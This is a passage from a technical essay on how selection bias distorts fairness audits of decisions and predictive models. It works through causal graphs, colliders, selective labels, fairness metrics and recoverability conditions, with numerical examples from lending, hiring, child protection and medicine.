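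### What a gap among the selected can still answer

Auditors may want to know whether the employer treats former interns from the two groups differently when it fills permanent jobs, rather than the disparity among all applicants. This difference in treatment is the direct effect of group membership at the later stage, and the apparent gap of zero in the first internship example was the correct estimate of it.

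The direct effect at one stage, the total effect across stages and the total effect among the people selected are different quantities and can even have different signs. Suppose 100 people from group 1 and 900 from group 0 apply for a job. The employer shortlists 40% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, then hires 50% of the shortlisted applicants from group 1 and 40% of those from group 0. No unrecorded factor affects both decisions. Among shortlisted applicants, belonging to group 1 raises the chance of being hired by 10 percentage points. Across both stages it raises the chance by 8 points, because the employer hires 20% of all group 1 applicants (0.4 × 50%) and 12% of all group 0 applicants (0.3 × 40%). A standard decomposition, which Zhao and colleagues apply to police stops, attributes 5 of these 8 points to the path through the shortlist and 3 to the direct path.

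Among the people actually shortlisted, the effect of group membership compares each person's chance of a job with what it would have been had they belonged to the other group from the start. Suppose the employer would shortlist 10% of applicants whichever group they belonged to, 30% only as members of group 1, and 20% only as members of group 0. The shortlist then has 310 names, including 180 group 0 members who would not have been shortlisted as members of group 1. For each of those 180, belonging to group 1 lowers the chance of a job from 40% to zero. Averaged over the whole shortlist, belonging to group 1 lowers the chance of a job by about 15 percentage points, although both stages favour that group. Zhao and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur without any unrecorded common cause, and they urge researchers not to infer the population effect from effects among the selected.

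The direct effect at the later stage is easier to interpret. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2022) sets out when selected records are enough to estimate it. In the paper's example, a police officer decides whom to arrest, and a prosecutor who sees only the written file decides whom to charge. The arrest comes after the officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. A study of the prosecutor can therefore treat the arrest as a pre-treatment variable, even if the officer discriminated. The corresponding experiment would change only the race stated in the file.

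Without an experiment, the study depends on an assumption that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability:

Y(a) ⊥ A | X, M = 1

Here Y(a) is the decision the prosecutor would make if the file gave the person's group as a, and X is everything else the analyst has recorded. In words, among arrested people with the same X, the prosecutor would have charged both groups at the same rate if every file had stated the same race. The study also needs overlap, meaning that both groups appear among every kind of case in the records. Under these two conditions the stage-specific effect equals

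Σₓ [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, X = x, M = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, X = x, M = 1)] × P(X = x | M = 1)

and the analyst can calculate every term from the records of arrested people. The analyst can check overlap in the data but cannot check ignorability. It fails if, for instance, prosecutors read witness statements that the analyst never receives, and such statements are more common in one group's cases. The analyst doesn't need to know why the officer made each arrest. In Gaebler and colleagues' simulated example, an analyst with the arrest report, the criminal history and the race on file can estimate the prosecutor's discrimination accurately even though unmeasured factors confound the arrests. Without the arrest report the estimate can be biased.

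The university example violates the assumption if X omits preparation. Once the auditor records preparation and compares people with the same level of it, both groups have the same pass rate, 80% at one level and 20% at the other, and the 18-point gap disappears. For the output of a predictive model, an auditor who can run the model may not need the assumption, because changing the group field while holding every other input fixed shows that field's effect on the output. If the model has no group field, the effect is zero by construction, but this doesn't explain how the other inputs came to differ between groups.

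How much a stage-specific result matters depends on the stage at which the analysis begins. Gaebler and colleagues observe that the total effect of race on charging among people the police have stopped is also a later-stage effect within the larger population of people the police have noticed. They do not rank one starting point above another. They concede that the approach is hard to apply when one person makes both decisions in quick succession, as when an officer stops somebody and then uses force. Researchers disagree about whether records of stops can answer the question in that case. Traag and Waltman add that a direct effect depends on how detailed the graph is. Inserting a mediator into an arrow from A to Y can eliminate the direct effect without changing the total effect.

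*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) separates the direct effect of group identity in one decision from the indirect effect of discrimination in other decisions. A single-stage study leaves out the indirect effect, which economists call systemic discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) illustrates this with a recruiter who evaluates candidates, a manager who uses the evaluations to hire, and a researcher who sees only the evaluations and hiring decisions. A manager who treats equal evaluations equally does not discriminate directly, but any bias in the evaluations carries over into the hiring decisions. In one of Bohren and colleagues' field experiments, racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which reduced those workers' chances of gaining the experience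 that later employers rewarded. An audit limited to experienced applicants would have missed much of the harm because it occurred in earlier rounds.

Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, measured both stages of Michigan's child protection system, in which telephone screeners decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate and investigators then decide whether to place the child in foster care. Using more than 200,000 allegations, they compared Black and white children with the same potential for later maltreatment at home. Nobody can observe that potential for a child who has been removed, so they relied on the near-random assignment of cases to staff and extrapolated from staff who had very few children placed.

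Screeners were 5 percentage points (8%) more likely to send calls about Black children to investigation. Among the calls they sent on, investigators were 1.7 points (50%) more likely to place Black children. Over all calls, the placement gap was 1.1 points (55%). An audit of investigators' files alone would find a larger gap in points than the gap over all calls, mainly because about 40% of calls never reach an investigator. It would also miss the screeners' contribution, which Baron and colleagues put at 13% to 19% of the total. Baron, Doyle and colleagues report in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* that earlier discrimination in screening meaningfully affects policies that use algorithmic recommendations to investigators to eliminate the total disparity in placements.

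### Why adjustment within the records does not restore the removed path

An analyst may try to fix a filtered dataset by controlling for more variables. This can close the path that selection opened if the dataset includes U, but it can't restore the path that selection removed. Every term in the formula for the stage-specific effect is conditional on M = 1, and adding covariates to X only divides the same people into smaller cells. In the first internship example, the job rate was 60% for interns in both groups, so the adjusted gap is also zero.

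The first row of the table of combined effects shows the result of adjusting for perfectly recorded ability. The analyst would find job rates of 80% for able interns and 30% for the others in both groups, so the apparent gap would fall from +15 points to zero. That is correct for the last stage of the process, but it would be a mistake to report it as the gap for the whole process, which is −6 points. The same mistake is possible even with complete data. Baron and colleagues use the term "included variables bias" for the error caused by controlling for a channel through which discrimination works in a regression.

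Restoring the path takes information about the people the filter dropped, but a modest amount can be enough if the filter is partial. *Constructing g-computation estimators* (2025) works through a vaccine trial with the same structure. The vaccine causes pain at the injection site, pain affects who completes the follow-up, and unmeasured poor general health contributes to both pain and disease. Ignoring pain leaves selection bias. The standard adjustment, which gives both arms the same mix of people with and without pain, is also biased, because pain is a collider. The solution is to estimate disease rates by pain level among those who finished in each arm, and then average them over the pain levels of everyone enrolled in that arm.

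For an audit, the equivalent formula is

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σₘ P(Y = 1 | A = a, M = m, S = 1) × P(M = m | A = a)

It holds if, among people with the same group and the same M, selection is unrelated to the outcome. Take the partial filter that kept 80% of former interns and 40% of other applicants. In the files, the job rate is 60% for former interns and 20% for the others. Weighting these rates by each group's internship rate among all applicants gives job rates of 52% and 36% for the two groups, which recovers the 16-point gap. Ordinary adjustment gives both groups the same internship rate, so it produces a gap of zero. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* derives a related correction for direct and indirect effects, which takes the distribution of some covariates from all patients referred to a transplant clinic. If the filter drops everyone with M = 0, however,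 the files contain no outcome rate for those people, and knowing how many of them each group had is not enough to calculate the gap.

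## Theory: selection on what happens after the outcome

In the downstream form, whether a record reaches the auditor depends on something that happened after the outcome or the decision. For example, a dataset might include bond cases only if the defendant asked for a review. The effect on a measured disparity depends on whether that later event was caused by a collider, by the outcome alone or by the model's decision.

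### A consequence of a collider

The worked example for the base form had two groups of 1,000 people, each with a 50% outcome rate. The filter kept 80% of positives and 40% of negatives in group 0, and 80% of both in group 1, so the auditor found rates of 66.7% and 50%. Now suppose this filter only decides who goes into the employer's archive, and the auditor receives a later extract. The extract covers 90% of those in the archive and, because other departments also hold papers, 30% of everyone else.

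| | Positives in the extract | Negatives in the extract | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 360 archived + 30 others | 180 archived + 90 others | 59.1% |
| Group 1 | 360 archived + 30 others | 360 archived + 30 others | 50% |

The false gap shrinks from 16.7 points to 9.1 because being in the extract suggests that someone was in the archive but doesn't prove it. Of the 660 people recorded from group 0, 120 were never in the archive. Ninety of them are negatives, whom the original filter tended to remove, so including all 120 brings the group's rate part of the way back to 50%.

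In the graph, being in the archive (W) is a collider between A and Y, and S is its descendant. Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, explain that conditioning on a descendant has an effect because it gives indirect information about its ancestors. Here that information is incomplete, so the path opens only partly. If q₁ is the chance of being recorded for people in the archive and q₀ the chance for everyone else, then

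P(S = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) × P(W = 1 | Y = y, A = a)

For group 0 this gives 78% for positives and 54% for negatives, so δ falls from 2 to 1.44. The rest of the arithmetic is the same as in the base form. q₁ and q₀ affect the gap only through their ratio, so an extract covering 9% of the archive and 3% of everyone else would also produce a gap of 9.1 points, while 90% and 10% would produce 13.8. If the later step favours people outside the archive, as a complaints office might, the error changes direction. With the 90% and 30% swapped, group 0's rate falls to 38.9% and group 1 appears to be 11.1 points ahead.

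Conditioning on a descendant of a collider can cause at least as much bias as conditioning on the collider. *Invariant Representation Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2020) offers a proof that conditioning on a noisy copy of a binary collider causes no more bias than conditioning on the original, but only when the collider splits the population in half and the bias has the same sign in both halves. The proof also averages the bias over the two halves, whereas an auditor has data only on the people with S = 1.

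Suppose instead that the archive takes 30% of positives and 10% of negatives from group 0, and 80% of positives and 30% of negatives from group 1. The true rates are again 50%. In the archive, the rates are 75% for group 0 and 72.7% for group 1, so group 1 looks 2.3 points worse. In an extract that again covers 90% of archived people and 30% of everyone else, the rates are 57.1% and 61.9%, so group 1 looks 4.8 points better. The gap reverses because archived people, who have high outcome rates in both groups, make up 79% of group 1's records in the extract but only 43% of group 0's.

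Nguyen and colleagues show why such reversals occur. On the covariance scale, the bias in the extract is a weighted difference between the biases among people with W = 1 and people with W = 0, and either term can be larger. They also give a rule for the sign of the false association when group and outcome are unrelated, both raise the chance of W, and W raises the chance of selection. The sign is positive if the joint effect of group and outcome on W is at least the product of their separate effects, and negative if it is at most their sum. In the example, the joint effect lies between the sum and the product, so the sign depends on how strongly W affects S.

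Researchers can select on a descendant without noticing. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* describes a hypothetical study of gout and rheumatoid arthritis that requires doctors to have confirmed gout by drawing fluid from a joint. Rheumatologists do this more often than primary care doctors, so most of the sample comes from a rheumatology clinic even though the study doesn't restrict it to one. As a result, gout falsely appears to protect against rheumatoid arthritis.

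### Sampling by result

Sometimes only the outcome affects whether a case enters the data. Epidemiologists select cases this way on purpose in case-control studies, where they recruit people with a disease and a comparison sample of people without it. A lender might give an auditor every defaulted loan and a random tenth of the repaid loans.

Suppose each group has 1,000 borrowers, and 900 in group 0 and 800 in group 1 repaid. The auditor runs a new model on the sample. The model approves 80% of group 0's repayers, 60% of group 1's repayers and 30% of the defaulters in both groups.

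| Measure | True values, groups 0 and 1 | True disparity | Values in the sample | Apparent disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate | 90% and 80% | −10 points | 47.4% and 28.6% | −18.8 points |
| Repayment odds | 9 and 4 | ratio of 0.44 | 0.9 and 0.4 | ratio of 0.44 |
| Approval rate, repayers | 80% and 60% | −20 points | 80% and 60% | −20 points |
| Approval rate, everyone | 75% and 54% | −21 points | 53.7% and 38.6% | −15.1 points |

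The odds ratio is the same in the sample and the population because δ is 0.1 in both groups. This equality follows from the graph, since the lender ignores group membership when it draws the sample, whereas in the base form it would be a coincidence. Didelez and colleagues prove that selection leaves the odds ratio unchanged if it is independent of group given the outcome, or independent of the outcome given the group. Under either condition, a gap of zero in the sample also means a gap of zero in the population, so the auditor can still test whether any disparity exists. *Multi-Source Causal Inference Using Control Variates* (2021) uses this odds ratio to combine outcome-sampled data with other datasets and estimate a causal effect.

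Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) prove in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that the repayment rates themselves cannot be recovered without outside information. They also explain how the gap can change even though group membership affects selection only through the outcome. The outcome is a "virtual collider" between group membership and all the unrecorded causes of the outcome, and S is its descendant. If group membership has no effect on the outcome, there is no such collider, so a true gap of zero stays at zero.

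The odds ratio is no longer protected from selection bias if the lender also uses group membership to select the sample. For example, the lender might pair each defaulter with a repayer of the same sex to make the comparison fair. Half of the men and half of the women in the sample would then have repaid, whatever the true rates. Didelez and colleagues describe the same limitation in a study of hormone therapy and transient cerebral ischemia, a temporary loss of blood flow to the brain. The study matched patients and controls by age, so nobody can use its data to estimate how age relates to the disease. If the lender matched borrowers by branch instead, the auditor could generally trust the odds ratio between the sexes only when comparing borrowers at the same branch, even if every branch had the same proportion of women.

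The approval rate among repayers remains unbiased for a different reason. It is calculated separately for each group's repayers, so taking a tenth of them changes their number but not, on average, the model's predictions for them. As Goel and colleagues' condition requires, selection is unrelated to the prediction once outcome and group are known. This would still be true if the lender took a tenth of one group's repayers and half of the other's, although the odds ratio for repayment would then be wrong.

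The condition fails when the later event depends on features the model uses. Suppose auditors see defaulted loans only if the lender sued, and lenders sue mainly over large loans, which the model tends to reject. The auditors would then see too few of the defaulters whom the model would approve, and the measured false-positive rate would be too low. If one group takes out more small loans, the error would probably differ between groups.

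Sampling by outcome also changes the scores of models trained on the sample. Someone with a 90% chance of repaying has odds of 9, which become 0.9 in the sample, so a model trained on the sample would give them a score of about 47%. The odds change by the same factor in both groups. In line with this, Pfohl and colleagues find that when selection depends only on the outcome, the best model for each group still satisfies sufficiency in the target population, but its scores no longer match the true rates.

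### Selection on the model's own decision

Suppose a lender keeps files only on the applicants its model approves, so that selection depends on Ŷ. Each group has 1,000 applicants. The model approves 600 from group 0, of whom 540 repay, and 400 from group 1, of whom 340 repay.

The true approval rates are 60% and 40%, but both are 100% in the files, so the 20-point gap disappears. An auditor can't calculate the odds ratio either, because the files contain no rejected applicants. If the lender also kept a random tenth of the rejected applications, the approval rates in the files would be 93.8% and 87%. That gap would still be too small, but the odds ratio would be correct, at 0.44.

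The auditor can't count the good applicants the model rejected either. Suppose 100 of the 400 people it rejected in group 0, and 300 of the 600 in group 1, would have repaid. Each group then has 640 good applicants, and the model approved 84% of them in group 0 and 53% in group 1. The files show a rate of 100% for both groups. Without information about the rejected applicants, the true gap in these rates could be anything from 64 points against group 1 to 43 points in its favour.

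The auditor can, however, measure precision, which is the repayment rate among approved applicants:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a)

The two sides are equal because the files include everybody with Ŷ = 1. Precision is 90% for group 0 and 85% for group 1, and the 5-point gap is correct. The auditor could also measure the precision of a stricter model, if that model approves only people already in the files. A more lenient model would approve people whose repayment nobody has observed.

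A correctly measured gap in precision may still have several causes. Fawkes and colleagues point out that a bank also sets interest rates, which affect whether borrowers repay. If the bank charged group 1 higher rates, its pricing could explain some of the 5-point gap.

### Selective labels

Many lenders keep rejected applications, and their data then have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for people who received a certain decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates the term with bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether that person fails to return. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge may set a bail amount, which the defendant may or may not pay. Whether the outcome becomes known can therefore depend on the defendant's money as well as on the judge.

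Medical researchers have long called a closely related problem verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from child welfare, hiring, content moderation and wildlife conservation. The problem is hard to avoid because, as D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from the decision system that people want to improve.

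Recording missing outcomes as zeros can worsen the bias. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the notation Y = ZY*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if it was observed and 0 otherwise. A rejected applicant therefore has Y = 0, just like a defaulter. In the lending example, an auditor who counted these zeros as defaults would calculate repayment rates of 54% and 34% for the two groups of applicants, although 64% of each group would repay.

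*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding data for cases on which human experts consistently agree, when there is reason to think their agreement reflects expertise. That assumption is risky in a fairness audit, because consistent rejection of one group may be what the auditor is investigating.

Selective labels also differ from cases in which the decision changes the outcome, as a medical treatment can. Goel and colleagues put those cases in a separate category, where each person's outcome may be recorded, but only under the decision that person received. For loans, they assume that approval does not change a person's chance of repaying.

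### The form depends on the disparity being audited

The same files on approved applicants can involve different forms of selection bias, depending on the auditor's question. If the auditor asks whether the model approves both groups equally often, approval is the outcome and causes selection, which is the downstream form. If the auditor asks whether applicants from both groups would repay equally often, repayment is the outcome and approval comes before it. Approval then acts as a filter, as admission did in the example of the university and its licensing exam, so the mediator form applies.

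| Question | Role of approval | Apparent gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model approve both groups equally often? | Outcome that causes selection | 0 | −20 points |
| Would applicants from both groups repay equally often? | Filter before the outcome | −5 points | 0 |
| Do approved applicants from both groups repay equally often? | Defines the target population | −5 points | −5 points |

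The 5-point gap is accurate for borrowers but not for all applicants. The model rejected 300 good applicants from group 1 and only 100 from group 0, while approving 60 people in each group who defaulted. This lowered group 1's repayment rate in the files relative to group 0's. Comparing borrowers with the same recorded features could remove this error if those features captured everything that linked approval to repayment.

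## Which fairness metrics survive which kind of selection

A filter can distort one fairness metric without changing another. In the degree example from the base form, the model scores graduates at 0.8 and everyone else at 0.2, which are their true outcome rates. The filter drops mostly negatives from group 0 but treats both outcomes alike in group 1. In the internship example from the mediator form, the filter keeps only former interns. Suppose a model there scores former interns at 0.6 and other applicants at 0.2, again their true rates. Both models approve anyone who scores above 0.5. The table gives gaps as group 1 minus group 0, in percentage points.

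| Metric | Degree example, true | Degree example, records | Internship example, true | Internship example, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 0 | −10 | −40 | 0 |
| Approval rate among positives (separation) | 0 | 0 | −25.6 | 0 |
| Outcome rate at the higher score (sufficiency) | 0 | −8.9 | 0 | 0 |

Only separation comes through the first filter intact, and only sufficiency comes through the second. For a fixed model, the records give each group's correct value if

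- demographic parity: Ŷ ⊥ S | A
- separation: Ŷ ⊥ S | Y, A
- sufficiency: Y ⊥ S | R, A

In the degree example, selection depends only on group and outcome, so the prediction adds no information about selection once both are known. In the internship example, an internship adds no information about the outcome beyond what is already in the score.

### Training on selected records

Developers also train many models on filtered data. Pfohl and colleagues determine whether the best possible model trained on selected records will satisfy a given metric in the target population. They do this for several causal graphs, which differ in whether the features X cause the outcome or the outcome causes them.

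| Graph | Direction | Difference between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X → Y | The mix of features | One group has lower incomes, but people with the same income repay equally often |
| Outcome shift | X → Y | The outcome at given features | Incomes are alike, but an unrecorded cause makes one group repay less often |
| Label shift | Y → X | How common the outcome is | A disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both |
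| Presentation shift | Y → X | The features at a given outcome | A disease is equally common in both groups but causes different symptoms |

In each direction, a "complex shift" combines the two differences. The theory considers Bayes-optimal models, which return the true probability of the outcome given their inputs. One kind uses only the features and returns P(Y = 1 | X). The other also uses group membership and returns P(Y = 1 | X, A), which makes it optimal within each group. Neither has estimation error, so more data would not improve either one.

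Without selection, a model that is optimal within each group always satisfies sufficiency. A model that uses only the features is guaranteed to satisfy it only under covariate shift, where group membership doesn't help predict the outcome once the features are known. In the other graphs, such a model comes close to satisfying sufficiency if group membership can be predicted almost perfectly from the features.

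With selection, a model carries over to the target population if its inputs, Z, d-separate S from Y. The reason is the identity

P(Y | Z) / P(Y | Z, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | Z) / P(S = 1 | Z, Y)

The right-hand side equals 1 when the outcome is unrelated to selection among people with the same inputs. If a bank based its lending decisions only on income and group membership, a model with both inputs would carry over. If loan officers also relied on an interview that predicts repayment, the interview would still connect S and Y, and the model might not carry over.

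For models that are optimal within each group on the selected records, Pfohl and colleagues' results are the same in every graph. A model is calibrated within a group if, for example, 70% of the group's members with a score of 0.7 have a positive outcome.

| Selection depends on | Sufficiency in the target population | Calibration within each group |
|---|---|---|
| X, A or both | Yes | Yes |
| Y alone | Yes | No |
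| Y together with X, A or both | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A model without group membership as an input has the same guarantees under covariate shift and neither guarantee in the other graphs.

Pfohl and colleagues checked part of this table in a simulation of the complex shift with X → Y. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on 50,000 selected records under each of three filters, then tested them on 20,000 records from the full population. The calibration curves matched the theory.

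The first filter depended on Y alone and kept 80% of positives and 40% of negatives. With this filter, a score of 0.5 from an optimal model corresponds to a true rate of 33% in either group.

The second filter, which depended on Y and A, kept 80% of negatives in both groups, but 50% of group 0's positives and 25% of group 1's. For a model optimal on the records it kept, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true rate of 62% in group 0 and 76% in group 1, so sufficiency fails. Selection on Y and X causes a similar problem because δ then varies with the features, so people with the same score can have different true rates.

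The third filter depended on X alone. The chance of selection fell from 100% at X = 0 to zero at X = ±2.5. In the simulation, about 31% of group 0 lies below −2.5, so the trees had no training records for these people and had to extrapolate. The d-separation rule gives no guarantee for people who had no chance of selection.

Pfohl and colleagues list a guarantee of separation only under label shift, and only if neither the model nor the selection uses A. The condition on selection looks stricter than necessary. Under label shift, people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in both groups. Any fixed model that uses only those features therefore has equal error rates in the target population, regardless of how its training data were selected. An auditor's records could still show a false gap in error rates if selection into the records depended on both features and group.

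The lack of a guarantee in the other graphs concerns the model's fairness and does not mean that an auditor would mismeasure it.

### Unequal error rates without selection

Suppose the records in the degree example are complete, but only 20% of group 1 has a degree, compared with 50% of group 0. The model's scores are still correct for everyone, so sufficiency holds. The model approves 400 of group 0's 500 positives (80%) and 160 of group 1's 320 positives (50%). It also approves 20% of group 0's negatives and 6% of group 1's.

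Pfohl and colleagues find that an optimal model can perform differently across groups in each of their graphs without selection. To look for the source of a gap, they compare a group's performance with that of the whole population, reweighted to have the same features as the group. In the example, this reweighting removes the difference. They also applied the method to Californian census survey data, in which 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people in the income task earned more than $50,000. Differences in features explained more of the performance gaps when predicting income than when predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

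Under covariate shift, a badly fitted model that ignores group membership passes this check as easily as the best model does. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that selection bias can invalidate both the plain and reweighted comparisons unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about the filter.

### Demographic parity without outcomes

Approval rates do not involve the outcome, which gives auditors a way round some filters. A group's approval rate is

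P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σₓ P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = a) × P(X = x | A = a)

The auditor gets the first factor by running the model and the second from the features of everyone in the group. If the auditor knows the features and group of the unselected people, they can compute demographic parity exactly, even without those people's outcomes. In the degree example, an auditor with the education records of all 2,000 people would find a 50% approval rate in both groups instead of the false 10-point gap, which is an instance of the problem that Favier and colleagues identified.

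Data with selective labels usually meet this requirement, as in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses the same property to search for fairer algorithms. It measures fairness by demographic parity and accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group. Sometimes the observed data show that the current algorithm is inefficient, whatever the missing outcomes are. The paper then constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set of missing outcomes.

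The calculation requires all the model's inputs. If the target population includes people who never applied, the lender's files won't contain their inputs. Equal approval rates also don't show whether the lender rejects more good applicants from one group, which is a question about separation.

### Counterfactual fairness

A model is counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to the other group. Checking this requires a causal model that estimates X(a), the features a person would have had as a member of group a. Such models usually assume that the unrecorded causes of different variables are independent and that group membership shares no cause with anything else in the model. Together, these assumptions imply

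X(a) ⊥ A

This condition is called ignorability, and researchers normally expect it only in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the treatment.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, accept that ignorability approximately holds for sex at birth in a country's whole population, but argue that it usually fails under selection. Their main example is a dataset of American law students with college grades and admission-test scores. Ignorability would mean that the men in this dataset, had they been born female, would on average have had the same grades and scores as the women in it. But if society discourages women from careers in law, some of these men might never have taken the test had they been born female.

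They make a similar point about disability. Someone who qualifies for law school despite a disability that halves their study time is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without the disability. A standard causal model would instead assign this person the counterfactual record of an average applicant who isn't disabled.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic prove that a model of the usual kind can produce the correct counterfactuals only if X(a) ⊥ A | S = 1. They describe three ways to justify this condition. The data could cover everybody, as in a census. Selection could be unrelated to the relevant variables, as in a random sample. Or the effects of group and features on selection could cancel exactly, an assumption they find hard to defend in practice.

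Some datasets directly contradict the condition. If it holds, women with any particular features can have a chance of selection no higher than

P(S = 1 | female) / P(S = 1 | male)

The Adult dataset, a common benchmark drawn from 1994 census records, is 33% female, while the American population was 50.9% female, so the limit is 0.475. The dataset includes everyone in those records who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning over $100 a year. A woman who met the rules therefore had a chance of inclusion of 1, which is above the limit, so no model of the usual kind can give the correct counterfactuals. Passing this test would not show that such a model is right.

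The same problem affects path-specific fairness, which treats some causal paths from group to outcome as acceptable and others as unfair. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic point out that two earlier analyses of the Adult dataset do not meet the conditions that guarantee their path-specific effects can be calculated.

A predictor that is counterfactually fair according to one of these models will satisfy demographic parity in the selected records, but it may not actually be counterfactually fair. A predictor that actually is counterfactually fair can violate demographic parity in those records. For example, if group membership does not affect education, changing someone's group would not change the degree model's prediction for them, yet the records show a 10-point gap in approvals.

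Those records do satisfy separation, and Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that this pattern is general. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to separation when selection depends on group and outcome, and to sufficiency when selection depends on group and the model's features.

An auditor could therefore test counterfactual fairness with an ordinary metric, but only under strong assumptions. Group membership must have no causal effect on the outcome, which rules out the mediator form. The features that group membership does affect must add no information about the outcome, and causal effects must not cancel by coincidence.

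### Selection as part of the measured gap

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, treat selection as one component of a disparity. Their standard model has hidden common causes that link group membership to L, a recorded cause of the outcome. An appendix replaces the common causes with a filter that depends on A and L. The measured gap in outcomes then divides into a direct effect of group membership, an indirect effect through mediators, and a selection term:

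Σₗ P(Y = 1 | A = 0, L = l, S = 1) × [P(L = l | A = 1, S = 1) − P(L = l | A = 0, S = 1)]

In the earlier university example, 80% of well-prepared applicants and 20% of the others passed the licensing exam. Well-prepared people made up 80% of the people admitted from group 1 and 50% of the people admitted from group 0. The selection term is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18, which accounts for the whole false gap of 18 points.

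The auditor can calculate every part of this from the records if they include preparation. But Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the formula is the same when hidden common causes, rather than selection, link A and L. If well-prepared people really were more common among group 1's applicants, the records could look identical, and an auditor who subtracted the 18 points would remove a real difference. The decomposition therefore depends on knowing, from outside the records, how the university chose its students.

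Even with that knowledge, the subtraction leaves an average over selected people. This average equals the gap in the target population only if the average effect of group membership is the same among selected people as among everyone. The method also assumes that selection does not depend on the outcome or on a mediator.

### Conditions for each metric

The table applies to an auditor who has only the selected records and tests a fixed model. "Zero stays zero" means a true gap of zero also appears as zero, although other gaps may change size. Sensitivity analysis, such as that of Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, estimates how far each metric can move on benchmark data.

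| Form of selection | Demographic parity | Separation | Sufficiency | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, A → S ← Y | Correct if predictions are unrelated to Y within each group | Correct if selection depends only on A and Y | Zero stays zero if δ is the same in both groups | Testable through separation if A has no effect on Y |
| Base, A → S ← L → Y | Correct if predictions are unrelated to L within each group | Correct if predictions are unrelated to L given A and Y | Correct at recorded scores if Y is unrelated to L given the score and A | Testable through sufficiency if the model uses L and A has no effect on Y |
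| Mediator, M → S | Correct if predictions are unrelated to M within each group | Correct if predictions are unrelated to M given A and Y | Correct at recorded scores if Y is unrelated to M given the score and A | Usual causal models fail unless effects cancel exactly |
| Downstream of the outcome, Y → W → S | Correct if predictions are unrelated to Y within each group | Correct if W depends only on A and Y | Zero stays zero if δ is the same in both groups | Testable through separation if A has no effect on Y |
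| Downstream of the decision, Ŷ → W → S | Zero stays zero if both groups face the same filter | Zero stays zero if both groups face the same filter | Correct at recorded scores if W depends only on A and Ŷ | Usual causal models fail if A affects the model's inputs, unless effects cancel exactly |

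## When the true disparity can be recovered exactly

An auditor can sometimes work out the true disparity even when selection has distorted the measured one. A quantity is recoverable if an unlimited number of selected records would determine it exactly, alone or together with stated assumptions or outside data. An estimate of a recoverable rate may still be imprecise in a small sample.

### Recovery from the records alone

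Bareinboim and colleagues define the idea for a rate such as P(Y | A). It is recoverable under a given causal graph if any two populations that fit the graph and produce the same selected records also have the same P(Y | A). They prove that, without outside data, this is true if and only if

Y ⊥ S | A

In that case P(Y | A) = P(Y | A, S = 1), so the rates in the records are already correct. Otherwise, no method can correct them without more data or stronger assumptions.

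The worked example for the base form fails this test. Group 0's recorded rate of 66.7% could come from a population with a true rate of 50% and the filter described earlier, or from one with a true rate of 66.7% and a filter that keeps everyone at the same rate. Both fit the graph, because an arrow from Y to S means only that Y may affect S. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such a pair exists for every graph that fails the test.

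The test can fail even if neither group nor outcome affects selection. Suppose the region where people grew up affects both their religion and whether a bank kept their files, while their parents' education affects both their religion and their ability to repay. Religion is then a collider between region and parents' education, so the two become correlated among people of the same religion. Even if the bank chose which files to keep based only on region, that choice would distort each religion's repayment rate.

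### Recovery with one outside figure

The odds ratio can be recovered under more kinds of selection than the rates can. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, derive the exact condition for recovering it. For S and each variable through which A affects S, measured variables must be able to separate that variable from A among people with the same outcome, or from Y within each group. One of their examples is a study that overestimated the effect of estrogen on endometrial cancer. Estrogen can cause bleeding, which leads women to see a doctor and so enter the data. Comparing women with the same bleeding status recovers the odds ratio.

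Auditors usually want a gap in rates, and Bareinboim and Pearl show that knowing the size of each group can be enough to get one. Take the lender that handed over every defaulted loan and a random tenth of the repaid ones. Group 1 makes up 47.1% of the repayers in the sample (80 of 170) and 66.7% of the defaulters (200 of 300). Because the lender sampled only by outcome, the same shares apply to all its borrowers. If the auditor learns that half of all borrowers belong to group 1, the overall repayment rate p must satisfy

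0.5 = 0.471p + 0.667(1 − p)

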